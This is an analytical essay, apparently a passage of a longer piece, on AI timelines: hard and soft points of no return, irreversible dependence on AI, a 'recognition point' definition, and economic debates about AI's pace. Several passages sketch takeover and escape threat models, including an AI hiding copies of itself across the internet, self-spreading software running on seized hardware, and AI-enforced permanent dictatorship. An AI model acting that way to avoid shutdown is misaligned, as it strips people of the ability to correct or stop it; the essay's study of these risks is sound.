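Gabriel Alfour's 2025 essay, discussed earlier, distinguishes a "hard" point of no return, when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off, from a "soft" one, when people could turn them off but lack the political will. This could happen because AI has become too bound up with the economy, the military or people's love lives. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first, is about as hard to recover from, and gets too little attention from people who worry about AI.

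The hard point is close to prepotence but easier to reach. For example, a system that hid copies of itself across the internet might be impossible to switch off even if it changed the world very little.

Alfour describes the soft point in two ways. When posting the essay online, Alfour wrote of systems that "we will not want to turn off", but the essay refers to a lack of geopolitical will. Either could be true without the other. Most citizens might want to switch off a system that their governments are determined to keep, or a government might want to act when voters are too fond of their AI companions to agree.

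One reader thought the soft point had clearly passed. Another brought up GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then restored for paying customers because the public liked it. That is decent evidence that affection for a model can lead a company to reverse a product decision, but much weaker evidence about what a government would do with a system it believed to be dangerous.

In response to the objection that political will rises and falls, Alfour used the term "soft point" only for a permanent loss of will. Someone who thinks the soft point has passed therefore has to explain why political will won't recover.

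Change may become irreversible because people forget how to manage without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive for so long that institutions could not justify it while AI was doing the job better. Institutions could remain dependent on AI without anyone capturing them, because each year they could compare the costs and sensibly decide to change nothing.

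Reversing a change may also get harder with delay. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn a skill faster when more of it already exists, so a society that has lost nearly all of a skill recovers it far more slowly than it lost it. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each new surgeon has to train with an experienced one, so the number of surgeons can at most double every ten years. A country that has lost half its surgeons could replace them in ten years. If it has kept only 1 percent of them, it needs between six and seven doublings, or about 66 years. Textbooks and recordings would presumably speed this up, but not enough to provide surgeons within a month.

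Formal channels for objecting might not help either. *Policy myopia* argues that an institution that lets people contest AI decisions, and appears to take their objections seriously, gains legitimacy that it can use to hand even more decisions to AI. This could happen, but a procedure that can overturn decisions also gives the public some influence, so much depends on how often objections succeed.

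There are reasons to expect people's will to return. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories in which people lose power to AI smoothly and gradually. It argues that public fear of AI already affects expert debate and can influence decisions and change the course of AI development, so the future is more likely to branch than to move steadily in one direction. This doesn't rule out an AI takeover attempt that happens regardless of public debate. The paper also warns against survivorship bias, since humanity's good luck so far doesn't guarantee good luck with cognitively superior AI.

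Economic reasons for keeping AI can also change. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once an AI system does a job more cheaply than a person, after allowing for risk, an organisation that minimises costs won't go back to the person. But the proof assumes that human costs and the organisation's constraints stay fixed and that switching is nearly free. A new law or a newly discovered danger in the AI could reverse the result. However, human costs will probably change in a way that makes it harder to go back. If the danger is discovered 20 years after the last accountant retired, the company will want to hire accountants, but there may be none.

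The objection to Alfour seems right about the early years of dependence but weaker for later ones. People can regain the will to act at any time, but acting on it may become increasingly difficult, until the soft point is hard to tell apart from practical irreversibility.

Political will is also useless without a means of acting on it. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended building an "off-switch" for AI before the political will to use it exists. The off-switch would be the technical, legal and institutional capability to impose strict limits on the most powerful systems, including ways to verify and enforce agreements. Without it, the public could become desperate to stop AI when no government knows how.

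### The four tests on four cases

Applying all these ideas to the same four cases makes it easier to see how much the ideas differ. The first case is electrification. The second is an open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. In the third, AI does most of the work in the economy and behaves well. In the fourth, a dictator uses obedient AI to stay in power permanently.

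| Case | Is going back too costly? | Unstoppable even if everyone agreed? | Would people lose if the AI were hostile? | Could people switch it off, but won't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | Yes | No | No, electricity has no aims | Yes, but they control how they use it |
| Open release of weights | For the copies, yes; for society, only if the model changes a lot | No, unless the model spreads by itself | Only if the model is powerful enough | No, because a few people can keep copies whatever others want |
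| Economy that depends on well-behaved AI | Yes | No, while the AI obeys a shutdown order | Probably | Yes |
| Permanent dictatorship with obedient AI | Yes | No, while the dictator can order the AI to stop | Probably | The dictator won't, and the subjects can't |

**Electrification.** On the looser wording of the soft point, the world passed it long ago, since practically nobody wants to turn off all the electricity. That wording is too broad, because almost any useful technology would meet it. People still control electricity in the ways that matter. They shut down dangerous lines, ban unsafe appliances and replace one kind of power station with another. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear plants in 2023 and used other sources of electricity instead. A better test for AI would be whether people could still bring themselves to switch off a *particular* system that they had good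 reason to think was dangerous, and whether they would have something to replace it with.

**Open release.** Once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model, no one can recall it. An ordinary release still isn't prepotent, because if everyone really agreed, everyone would delete their copies. In practice, a few people who refuse are enough to keep the model available. The test for prepotence assumes unanimous agreement, so it can't detect a problem that comes entirely from disagreement. The soft point doesn't describe this case well either, since a government could be very willing to remove the model and still fail.

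The answer would change if the software could spread without human help. In issue 467 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark describes a prototype that moves between computers and runs openly available models on the hardware it takes over. Critch and Krueger imagine a release mattering in another way, when one group is running a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability and a second group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent AI.

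**Dependence on well-behaved AI.** *The enrichment paradox* concludes that AI that never fails is not the safest kind in the long run, because it gives people no reason to keep up their own skills. It recommends regular exercises, like fire drills, in which people do the work themselves. These would have little effect on whether a hostile AI could win, but they would make it easier to do without AI.

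People could also lose the ability to stop such an economy without anyone choosing that outcome. Critch and Krueger describe companies that run themselves and gradually take over finance, manufacturing, mining and forestry. People have some bargaining power as long as these companies need human workers or customers. If the companies can supply one another with everything they need, people lose that power, and the economy as a whole might be prepotent even though no single system in it is.

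**Dictatorship.** *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how persuasive AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a small group lock in its control over society, perhaps permanently. Dictators have always needed human supporters, who might change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that it would be much easier to ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters.

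This AI isn't prepotent by Critch and Krueger's test, because "every human" includes the dictator, who could order it to stop. This is a soft point of no return for the dictator, who could switch the machines off but doesn't want to, and a hard one for the subjects, who can't. If the dictator then has the AI enforce a constitution that even the dictator can't amend, the point of no return becomes hard for everyone, and the AI also becomes prepotent if the changes it enforces are large enough.

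Alexander treats a permanent dictatorship as a separate kind of bad outcome, one that could happen even if the AI isn't trying to kill anyone. A forecaster concerned only with extinction might leave it out. Someone living under it would probably date the point of no return to the day the dictator won.

The same methods could protect something good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI might help a world government's constitution last for an extremely long time, and such a constitution could guarantee everyone's rights. But its drafters would have to get it right. The *Overview* asks readers to imagine AI systems trained on the values of the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with the results. Locking in even well-meant values could stop later generations from correcting them.

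### How far apart the dates can be

Most rich countries had probably become too dependent on electricity to go back by the middle of the twentieth century. More than 70 years later, they still control it. For AI, an invented history shows how widely the dates could spread:

- In 2034, hospitals, banks and farms rely on AI so heavily that giving it up would cost many lives.
- In 2040, the last serious political party that wants to restrict AI dissolves, and no government will consider switching it off.
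- In 2055, AI runs enough of industry and government that people would lose if it turned against them.
- In 2070, governments remove the last means of shutting it down, because they trust it more than they trust each other.

Four forecasters could each correctly predict the date of "irreversible" change in this history and still give answers as much as 36 years apart, because they mean different kinds of change. The AI never turns against anyone, so *T*(misaligned) never comes. People in 2100 might think their grandparents made a series of good decisions or were extremely lucky.

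The events could also come in a different order and much closer together. Suppose that in 2030 a system escapes from the company that built it, and it can already invent and build whatever it needs to replace human workers. Within a few months nobody could stop it, and people would lose if it tried to get rid of them. But hospitals and banks could still manage without AI, many people would still have the same jobs as the year before, and most of the public would badly want to switch it off.

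## The point when nobody significant relies on the past

Under the rival definition, an AI timeline is a prediction of when nobody significant will still rely on the past to forecast the future. This could happen after the point of no return. For example, humanity could lose control of AI in 2030 while economists still forecast the 2030s from the 2010s.

This definition comes from a LessWrong thread. A user named faul_sname had objected to timelines with no stated milestone, because no obvious final event will show how things turned out for humanity. The user also found "the last time people can affect the future" too vague a milestone. In faul_sname's view, it was already too late to stop the spread of AI that can understand human language, but the deadline for preventing machines from making computing hardware from raw materials without human help was still well ahead.

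Someone replied that forecasters who don't name a milestone usually mean the time when "there are no significant deniers". The reply also described this as the time when the world has changed so much that nobody, or nobody whose views the forecaster respects, still takes the past as "any indication of the future on any relevant dimension". The person replying found the point of no return hard to work with because it might pass decades before most people noticed.

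### Admitting the change and giving up the past

Either of the reply's two descriptions could come true without the other, although the reply joins them with an "or" as if they meant the same thing. There could be no significant deniers while many people still relied on the past. Nobody today denies that electricity changed everyday life, yet power grid engineers forecast this winter's demand from previous winters. Every economist in 2045 might likewise agree that AI had transformed the economy and still use data from the 1990s to predict how much people will save for old age.

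For the reverse case, suppose that growth, prices and employment behave so strangely for three years that every respected economist stops relying on the old data. Half of them blame AI. The other half blame a trade war, so they are deniers even though they no longer rely on the past.

It also isn't clear what a denier has to deny. It might be the claim that AI matches human experts, that it has transformed the economy, or that it is dangerous, and many people would accept one of these and reject another. The sceptical position also moves over time, so if a denier is whoever expects the least from AI, there will always be deniers. In the first post of her Substack newsletter, Helen Toner recalls an older debate in which people with "long timelines" saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced within, say, 30 years. Someone who expects it in 15 years would have been a believer in that debate,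 but might now be the most sceptical person in a discussion.

The wording about the past at least concerns something people do, which others can sometimes observe. That wording defines the recognition point.

### The singularity as a limit on prediction

People were talking about a limit of this kind in the 1950s. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote a memoir of his late friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, he recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster. This acceleration gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

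Both men were mathematicians, and the phrase has a technical meaning. A singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/*x*² grows without limit as *x* approaches 0 from either side, but at an essential singularity a function approaches neither a single value nor infinity. The function *e*^(1/*x*) is about 22,000 when *x* is 0.1 and about 0.00005 when *x* is −0.1. If *x* can also be a complex number, the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value within any region around 0, however small. Ulam may have used the term loosely, but it fits, because people can't even say whether the future will be very good or very bad.

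Ulam described von Neumann's forecasting with another term from the same branch of mathematics, "analytic continuation", which means working out a function's values in a new region from its values in an old one. Von Neumann knew an enormous amount of history and projected it forwards. By Ulam's account, most of his guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War and about the war itself were amazingly correct. When the war ended, he expected another calamity almost immediately, but it never came. Ulam suspected that he treated historical events too rationally, perhaps because of game theory. So a forecast from history may fail because the forecaster misread history, even if history is still a good guide.

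Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, takes the original singularity to be an event "not to be predicted from anything that came before". This goes further than Ulam's sentence, because someone who sees technology accelerating towards a singularity is predicting it from what came before, even though the past doesn't reveal what the world will be like afterwards. Von Neumann's 1955 Fortune essay, *Can we survive technology*, has the same structure. He traced a technological crisis back as far as 1914, expected it to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and wrote that nobody could say when or how it would end.

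The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas he saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. According to Vinge, science fiction writers noticed the problem early because their work depends on extrapolation. They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years in the future, but now their most diligent extrapolations soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

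Vinge still relied on extrapolation for his dates. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and largely on that basis he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. To describe the month or two after its arrival, he had only analogies, mainly the rise of humankind. He needed the past even to write about the end of its usefulness, so it is hard to imagine a world in which nobody uses it.

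Vinge's singularity can also fall on a different date from the recognition point, because it comes when people's models stop working, while the recognition point comes when respected people stop using them. Vinge thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. In that case the singularity would come first, and actuaries, for example, would still be using their old tables the next day. The recognition point could also come first, if respected people gave up models that would have worked for another ten years.

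### What the wording demands

The reply lets each predictor decide who is **significant**, so each has their own list. In the earlier example, Tom said AI was fifteen years away because the last economist he respects would give up extrapolating in 2041. Suppose this economist dies in 2035, and everyone else Tom respects gave up in 2034. Tom's milestone then arrives in 2035, six years early, though nothing about AI has changed. Ines, who never respected that economist, would have predicted 2034.

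**Using the past.** A simple model of a forecast shows how strict this condition is:

*forecast* = *w* × (projection from pre-AI data) + (1 − *w*) × (what the forecaster would otherwise expect)

Here *w* is the weight the forecaster gives the old data. Suppose those data suggest economic growth of 3 percent a year, and the forecaster would otherwise expect 20 percent. If *w* is one half, the forecast is 11.5 percent. If *w* is one tenth, it is 18.3 percent, and most people would say this forecaster had given up on the past. But the condition in the reply is that nobody uses the past as *any* indication, which requires *w* to be exactly zero. Hardly anyone would set it that low, because even poor evidence usually deserves a little weight.

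People also rely on the past while claiming not to. A researcher may say that we can learn nothing more from history and still pay into a pension whose value depends on shares doing about as well as they did in the twentieth century.

**Any relevant dimension.** If people only had to stop using the past as a guide on one dimension, the recognition point would have come long ago. Computers have played chess better than any human since about 1997, and nobody now uses earlier results to predict a match between the world champion and the best program. The reply clearly means that people have stopped using the past as a guide on *every* relevant dimension. But astronomers will go on using old observations to predict eclipses. The word "relevant" presumably excludes eclipses, but it is less clear whether it excludes birth rates, land prices or how often juries convict. One of these could easily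 keep its old pattern for a century after everything else had changed.

The wording is also unclear about how far ahead "the future" is. An observer might rely completely on the past to predict next month's bread sales, somewhat for next year's unemployment, and not at all for the economy of 2060. For Vinge's novelists, the distant future became unpredictable first. A forecaster who means that people will stop relying on the past even to predict next year has a much later date in mind.

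### Five hard cases

Suppose everyone a forecaster respects has stopped relying on the past except one stubborn demographer. Under the reply's wording, the recognition point hasn't arrived, so one person can delay it for decades. The problem gets worse as the list of respected people grows. The second column of the table below gives invented probabilities that any one respected person will have stopped relying on the past by a certain year. If people decided independently, the probability that all of them had stopped would be that number raised to the power of the number of people.

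| Year | One person | All of 5 | All of 20 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2035 | 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 2040 | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2045 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 2050 | 99.8% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

The more people a forecaster respects, the longer that forecaster's timeline. The median is 2030 for a forecaster who respects one person, between 2040 and 2045 for 20 people, and between 2045 and 2050 for 100. Real experts read each other's work and often change their minds together, which would make these dates earlier. Requiring only 90 percent of the list to give up the past, instead of everyone, makes them earlier by much more. The chance that at least 18 people out of 20 have given up the past is 21 percent in 2035 and 92 percent in 2040. For at least 90 out of 100, it is 0.6 percent in 2035 and 99 percent in 2040. The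 median then falls between 2035 and 2040 for both lists.

A forecaster who expects enormous change *because* of past trends is a more awkward case. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky says that no measure of the "weirdness of the world" rises regularly every year, so nobody can project one forwards. He looks instead for trends in underlying facts, such as the size and cost of AI models, and compares this to water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit and isn't bubbling yet, but will at 212.

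Karnofsky's other example is January 2020, when few people had COVID-19 but the number was growing exponentially. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every three days, more than 100 million will have it after 60 days, unless something slows it down. Someone who projected the number of full hospital beds would have expected an ordinary spring, while someone who projected the number of infections would have expected an emergency. Both would have been relying on the past, but on different parts of it. By the reply's wording, the person who projected infections would count as not yet having recognised what was coming, even though they understood it best.

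Trend forecasters also rely on the past, so expecting dramatic things shouldn't exempt them. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular writer on the singularity, found 7 percent of them accurate, and listed the assumption that past trends will continue among the things Kurzweil relied on. It would be better to specify which part of the past people have to stop relying on. The natural candidates are pre-AI base rates, meaning how often things happened, or how fast they changed, before AI had much effect.

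This also helps if a consensus forms and then dissolves. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many investors decided that the usual ways of valuing a company no longer applied, but they returned to them a few years later. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that something similar may be happening with AI. It compares the way people talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising but is really looping, and guesses that in 2028 people will say AGI is a little further off than they thought but still very close. The post is about how people talk, and it grants that AI has made meaningful advances. But the recognition point also depends partly on what people say, so the definition could be met during a wave of excitement in 2029 and no longer be met after a disappointment in 2031. Requiring the consensus to last for some years would exclude most bubbles.

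People might also start relying on the past again for a good reason. Suppose AI raises growth to 20 percent a year in 2035, and it stays there. By 2050 economists will have 15 years of data on the new economy, and they should extrapolate from it. If "the past" means all earlier data, they will be relying on the past again and the recognition point will have been temporary, but this isn't so if it means only pre-AI data.

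If no people are left, it is trivially true that nobody relies on the past, which could distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 35 percent chance that respected people will have stopped relying on the past by 2040, and another 15 percent chance that AI will have killed everyone by then without giving them time to change their minds. Taken literally, the definition makes 2040 the median, even though nobody recognised anything in nearly a third of the worlds where the milestone has arrived. If the definition requires living observers, the forecaster's chance for 2040 is 35 percent, and the 15 percent needs to be reported separately.

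In a less grim version, people are alive but leave all the forecasting to AI systems, which use whatever old data is helpful. The word "nobody" in the reply leaves open whether those systems count as observers.

Finally, a predictor can bring the recognition point closer by no longer respecting anyone who disagrees. In a forum argument about what to call a "long" timeline, one forecaster mentioned that everyone he considered reasonable fell within a certain range. He added that he wasn't presenting his view as a consensus, and he may have judged those people on other grounds. But if he considered them reasonable partly because they fell within the range, their agreement is no evidence for it. Losing respect for someone over a disagreement is sometimes justified, because a person who insists in a downpour that it isn't raining does deserve less trust about the weather. It is safer for predictors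 to list in advance the people whose agreement will count than to forbid themselves from ever losing respect for anyone.

### A repaired definition

A version that copes with most of these cases might run as follows. The recognition point for a panel named on 1 January 2027 is the first date from which, for five years without a break, at least 90 percent of its living members meet two conditions:

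- For each of three quantities taken separately, they give less than a 10 percent chance that its average over the next ten years will lie within the range of its ten-year averages between 1970 and 2019. The quantities are growth in world output, growth in world energy use, and the share of working-age adults in rich countries who have paid work.
- They name AI as the main reason.

If fewer than half of the original members are alive and answering, the recognition point can't arrive.

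A member who extrapolates AI trends and expects growth of 25 percent a year would meet the first condition on growth, even though the forecast relies entirely on past data. A trade war or a nuclear war would not meet the second condition. The five-year period rules out short bubbles, but not one that lasts six years.

The repaired test classifies panel members by their conclusions, not their reasoning. A member who ignored history, carefully studied shortages of electricity and skilled labour, and concluded that growth would stay at 3 percent would count as relying on the past. The three quantities might also miss the change that matters, just as a growth threshold can miss a slow handover of decisions to AI.

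Panel members' answers will depend on how the questions are phrased. Karnofsky describes a survey published in 2017, in which 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was about 2061. A random subset estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their median was about 2138, though the first achievement should quickly lead to the second. The median date for automating AI research, only one of those tasks, was about 2104. Karnofsky concludes that the researchers weren't thinking very hard. A panel that answered every year would probably think harder, but that might not be enough to close a gap of almost 80 years between two phrasings.

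Nobody could confirm that the recognition point had come until five years afterwards. By the 2050s, many of the panel would be dead or retired. The organisers could appoint replacements, but they would then have to decide who was worth listening to, which the fixed list was supposed to prevent. People would disagree even about the first list. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* wanted milestones that are measurable and uncontroversial, and predicted that people would disagree for years about whether AI had become able to take over from humanity. The repaired definition is measurable but will still be controversial. Its main advantage is that people would argue about the panel in 2027, before anyone knew which choice of members would prove them right.

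The biggest drawback of the repaired definition may be that it no longer describes the reply's original idea, which was a world so obviously different that nobody would need a panel to tell them.

### Whether forecasters usually mean this

The reply says "I think" this is the usual unstated meaning, but gives no data for the claim. Some evidence supports it. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, reports that one of the two big uses of the term is to predict a phase change, after which "things will be a whole other way". Someone discussing the title of *AI 2027* told its writers not to worry much about the title if, by the end of 2027, no one thought AI was on track to remain a "normal technology". The commenter proposed this test unprompted, and it describes a recognition point without using the term.

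But Toner's phase change is a change in the world, which could happen while respected people still denied it. Lists of the events that a timeline might lead up to tend to leave out recognition. *Enough about AI timelines* asks what timelines now lead up to, and suggests AGI, the point of no return and some level of superintelligence. tlevin's list of the usual answers contained only things that AI can do. A few writers on two or three forums can't establish what most forecasters mean, but they make it unlikely that one unstated meaning is standard.

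A fairly cheap survey could test the claim. It would ask people who had given an unexplained date, say 2030, to imagine that a company builds a system that year that can do any job done from a computer, but that economists they respect go on extrapolating from the twentieth century until 2041. It would then ask whether their own forecast was right. Anyone who meant the recognition point would have to say no, but most people would probably say yes.

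The reply looks stronger as an account of how people expect an argument about timelines to end. Few forecasters write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast has come true. Without them, the argument goes on until nobody worth arguing with disputes the result. A forecaster who pictures the arrival of AGI may also picture the end of that argument, without noticing that the two could be years apart. On this reading, "no significant deniers" is the standard people use by default when they haven't set resolution criteria.

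The reply's author doubted that timelines had ever been very useful, because there are too many unknowns and people keep changing their behaviour in response to one another's decisions and predictions. The author thought that "short", "long" and "never" give a sense of how someone thinks, and that anything more granular is delusional. The feedback problem applies especially to the recognition point, since whether one expert stops relying on the past depends partly on whether the others have. But even a very wide forecast is informative, since someone who has no idea whether the date will be 2035 or 2065 may be quite sure that it won't be next year.

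## Who still treats the past as a guide

In December 2026 many serious people still use the past to predict what AI will do to society, so the recognition point hasn't arrived on any reading that requires everyone to stop. How near it is depends on which of three beliefs people hold:

- AI is important and will change many jobs and industries.
- AI will transform society, at least as much as electricity did.
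- Patterns from before AI no longer show what to expect.

Only the last belief brings the recognition point closer, but people who hold it and people who reject it will both answer "yes" if a pollster asks whether AI will transform society.

### Decades from invention to effect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but they still treat the past as a guide. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four steps: inventing new methods (such as large language models), building products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. Different factors limit the speed of each step. Earlier technologies spread slowly and unevenly, so they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

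Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, three to turn into products, and fifteen to spread through hospitals and banks. If AI cut the invention to a week, the whole process would still take about 18 years. This argument holds only if AI doesn't shorten the later steps too. A system that could rewrite a bank's software and retrain its staff would shorten them, though it couldn't speed up the regulator's review.

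Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Because people often take "normal" to mean minor, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that the word doesn't mean "mundane or predictable". In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." By that comparison, he expects something close to Karnofsky's transformative AI.

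He added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. The original essay uses the past as a guide only to how fast change comes, not to what the change will be. It points out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

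*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI continues what earlier technologies did. The logic of the objection is right, since farming took thousands of years to spread and was still unprecedented. But a slow arrival would give people time to adapt, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want to establish.

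Narayanan's newest evidence comes from recent experience with AI. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research its model Claude was leading. Narayanan replied that software engineering should set the default expectation. A year earlier, people had hoped or feared that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. This is a good reason to doubt that automating tasks automates a whole profession. But it extrapolates from a year of experience with AI, so it wouldn't count as relying on the past under a definition limited to pre-AI base rates.

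### The odds of living in special times

The essayist Freddie deBoer has a more general reason for expecting continuity. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), he borrows from cosmology the rule that observers shouldn't assume they occupy a privileged place. If humanity lasts 300,000 years, a 100-year life covers a tiny share of its history, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within that life. He adds that people are inclined to think their own times matter because they want to matter. DeBoer accepts that somebody has to live in a special time, but he wants extraordinary evidence from anyone who claims to.

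DeBoer put the share at 0.33 percent. Scott Alexander pointed out in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that the correct figure is 0.033 percent, but his main objection was to counting calendar years. DeBoer's calculation works for asteroids, which are as likely to strike in one century as in another. A new weapon or a technological revolution is much more likely in a century with a lot of technological progress, so Alexander asked how much of all progress had happened in deBoer's lifetime.

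World output had roughly tripled in deBoer's lifetime, from $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion. Alexander measured growth proportionally, because a rise in crop yields from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than one from 10,000 to 10,100. By that measure, about 20 percent of all economic growth happened in deBoer's lifetime, or about 15 percent using productivity. There have been two changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so Alexander doubled the 15 percent to get about a 30 percent chance of such a change in a given modern lifetime.

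The 20 percent figure depends on the starting point. A tripling is a fifth of all proportional growth if the economy has tripled five times, a 243-fold increase. If the count starts with a million hunter-gatherers living on the equivalent of $1,000 a year each, the economy has grown 120,000-fold and deBoer's tripling is about 9 percent of the total. Doubling that gives 18 percent. Alexander's method is imprecise, but any sensible starting point gives an answer hundreds of times larger than deBoer's.

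DeBoer answered in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that progress has slowed since about 1970 and may slow further. He imagined one American moving from 1910 to 1960 and finding that most households had plumbing, electric light, refrigerators and cars, and another moving from 1960 to 2010 and finding better versions of the same things. Infant mortality fell from about 15 percent to 2.6 percent in the first period and to 0.6 percent in the second.

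Those figures support either side. The earlier improvement saved 124 babies per thousand births and the later one saved 20. But the death rate fell by 83 percent in the earlier period and 77 percent in the later one, so proportional progress barely slowed. DeBoer is right about how much daily life changed, but the proportional measure is enough for Alexander to show that a modern lifetime contains an unusual amount of progress.

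Alexander and deBoer both still use the past as a guide. Alexander extrapolated his 30 percent from history, though he thinks direct evidence should quickly override it. One of deBoer's readers made the same point by comparing nuclear weapons to an aeroplane losing a wing, after which the low rate of crashes per flight is no comfort.

In February 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a wager that the American economy would stay "normal" for three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's explanation that he chose economic statistics because people can keep changing what terms like AGI mean. The LessWrong user zeshen listed several of the conditions. On 14 February 2029, unemployment must be no higher than 18 percent, no official occupational category may have lost half its jobs, and output must be no more than 35 percent above its 2026 level. Productivity must not have grown by more than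 8 percent in any year or 20 percent over the three years.

These limits are very wide. Productivity could grow by 6 percent a year, about three times its post-war average, and deBoer could still win. He could also lose because one small occupation collapsed, which is why zeshen sided with him on everything except that condition. Manifold's market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* stood at 61 percent in February 2026. The other 39 percent is therefore a poor measure of how many traders expected AI to transform the economy.

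### Growth, wages and the price of ideas

The economist Bryan Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his wager with Karnofsky on whether the world economy will change dramatically by the end of 2044. Karnofsky suspects that it will, but hasn't decided whether the change will be very good or very bad.

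In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), Robin Hanson argues that AI's large gains are mostly in mathematics and coding and haven't done much for other jobs. If AI had made programmers far more productive, he would expect the total paid to programmers to have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. This test assumes that customers want much more software when it gets cheaper. If they want only a little more, or if AI does the extra work itself, total pay could stay flat or fall even as productivity rose sharply.

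*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the debate over AI's future, cites a 2020 finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep making discoveries at the same rate, a society would have to double its research effort every 13 years, which is an increase of about 5.5 percent a year. Human researchers alone eventually can't sustain that increase, and growth slows. But if AI can do the work of researchers, effort might grow much faster than 5.5 percent a year, and growth could accelerate even if research productivity kept halving at the same rate.

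The main economic dispute about recursive self-improvement is whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would be strong enough to sustain itself. Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger. Naam still expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and Smith, introducing Naam's argument, wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

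Economists also differ in how far ahead they are willing to forecast. Daron Acemoglu, who expects small effects, limited his analysis to ten years and was sceptical of longer forecasts. Others conclude that AI could transform productivity within decades, especially if AGI arrives. Readers can easily mistake Acemoglu's caution about the 2040s for a forecast that they will resemble the 2010s.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

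Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expected it to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

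Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. AI is best at mathematics when the problem is precisely stated and the answer can be checked. Ord had written that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, since companies want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. A great many attempts, using ideas from neighbouring fields, might be enough to find one.

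Patel also had direct evidence. OpenAI's heaviest users of internal coding agents increased their spending on them from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development in February and more than 26 percent in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

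Dean Ball, in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), reports two doubts about METR's study: that Anthropic had withheld much of the data, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, which partly answers these doubts. The doubling still covers only well-specified tasks, and much of people's work is hard to specify.

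Patel had argued for a year and a half that models were limited in their usefulness because they learn poorly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, but has changed position on how soon AI research will produce something better.

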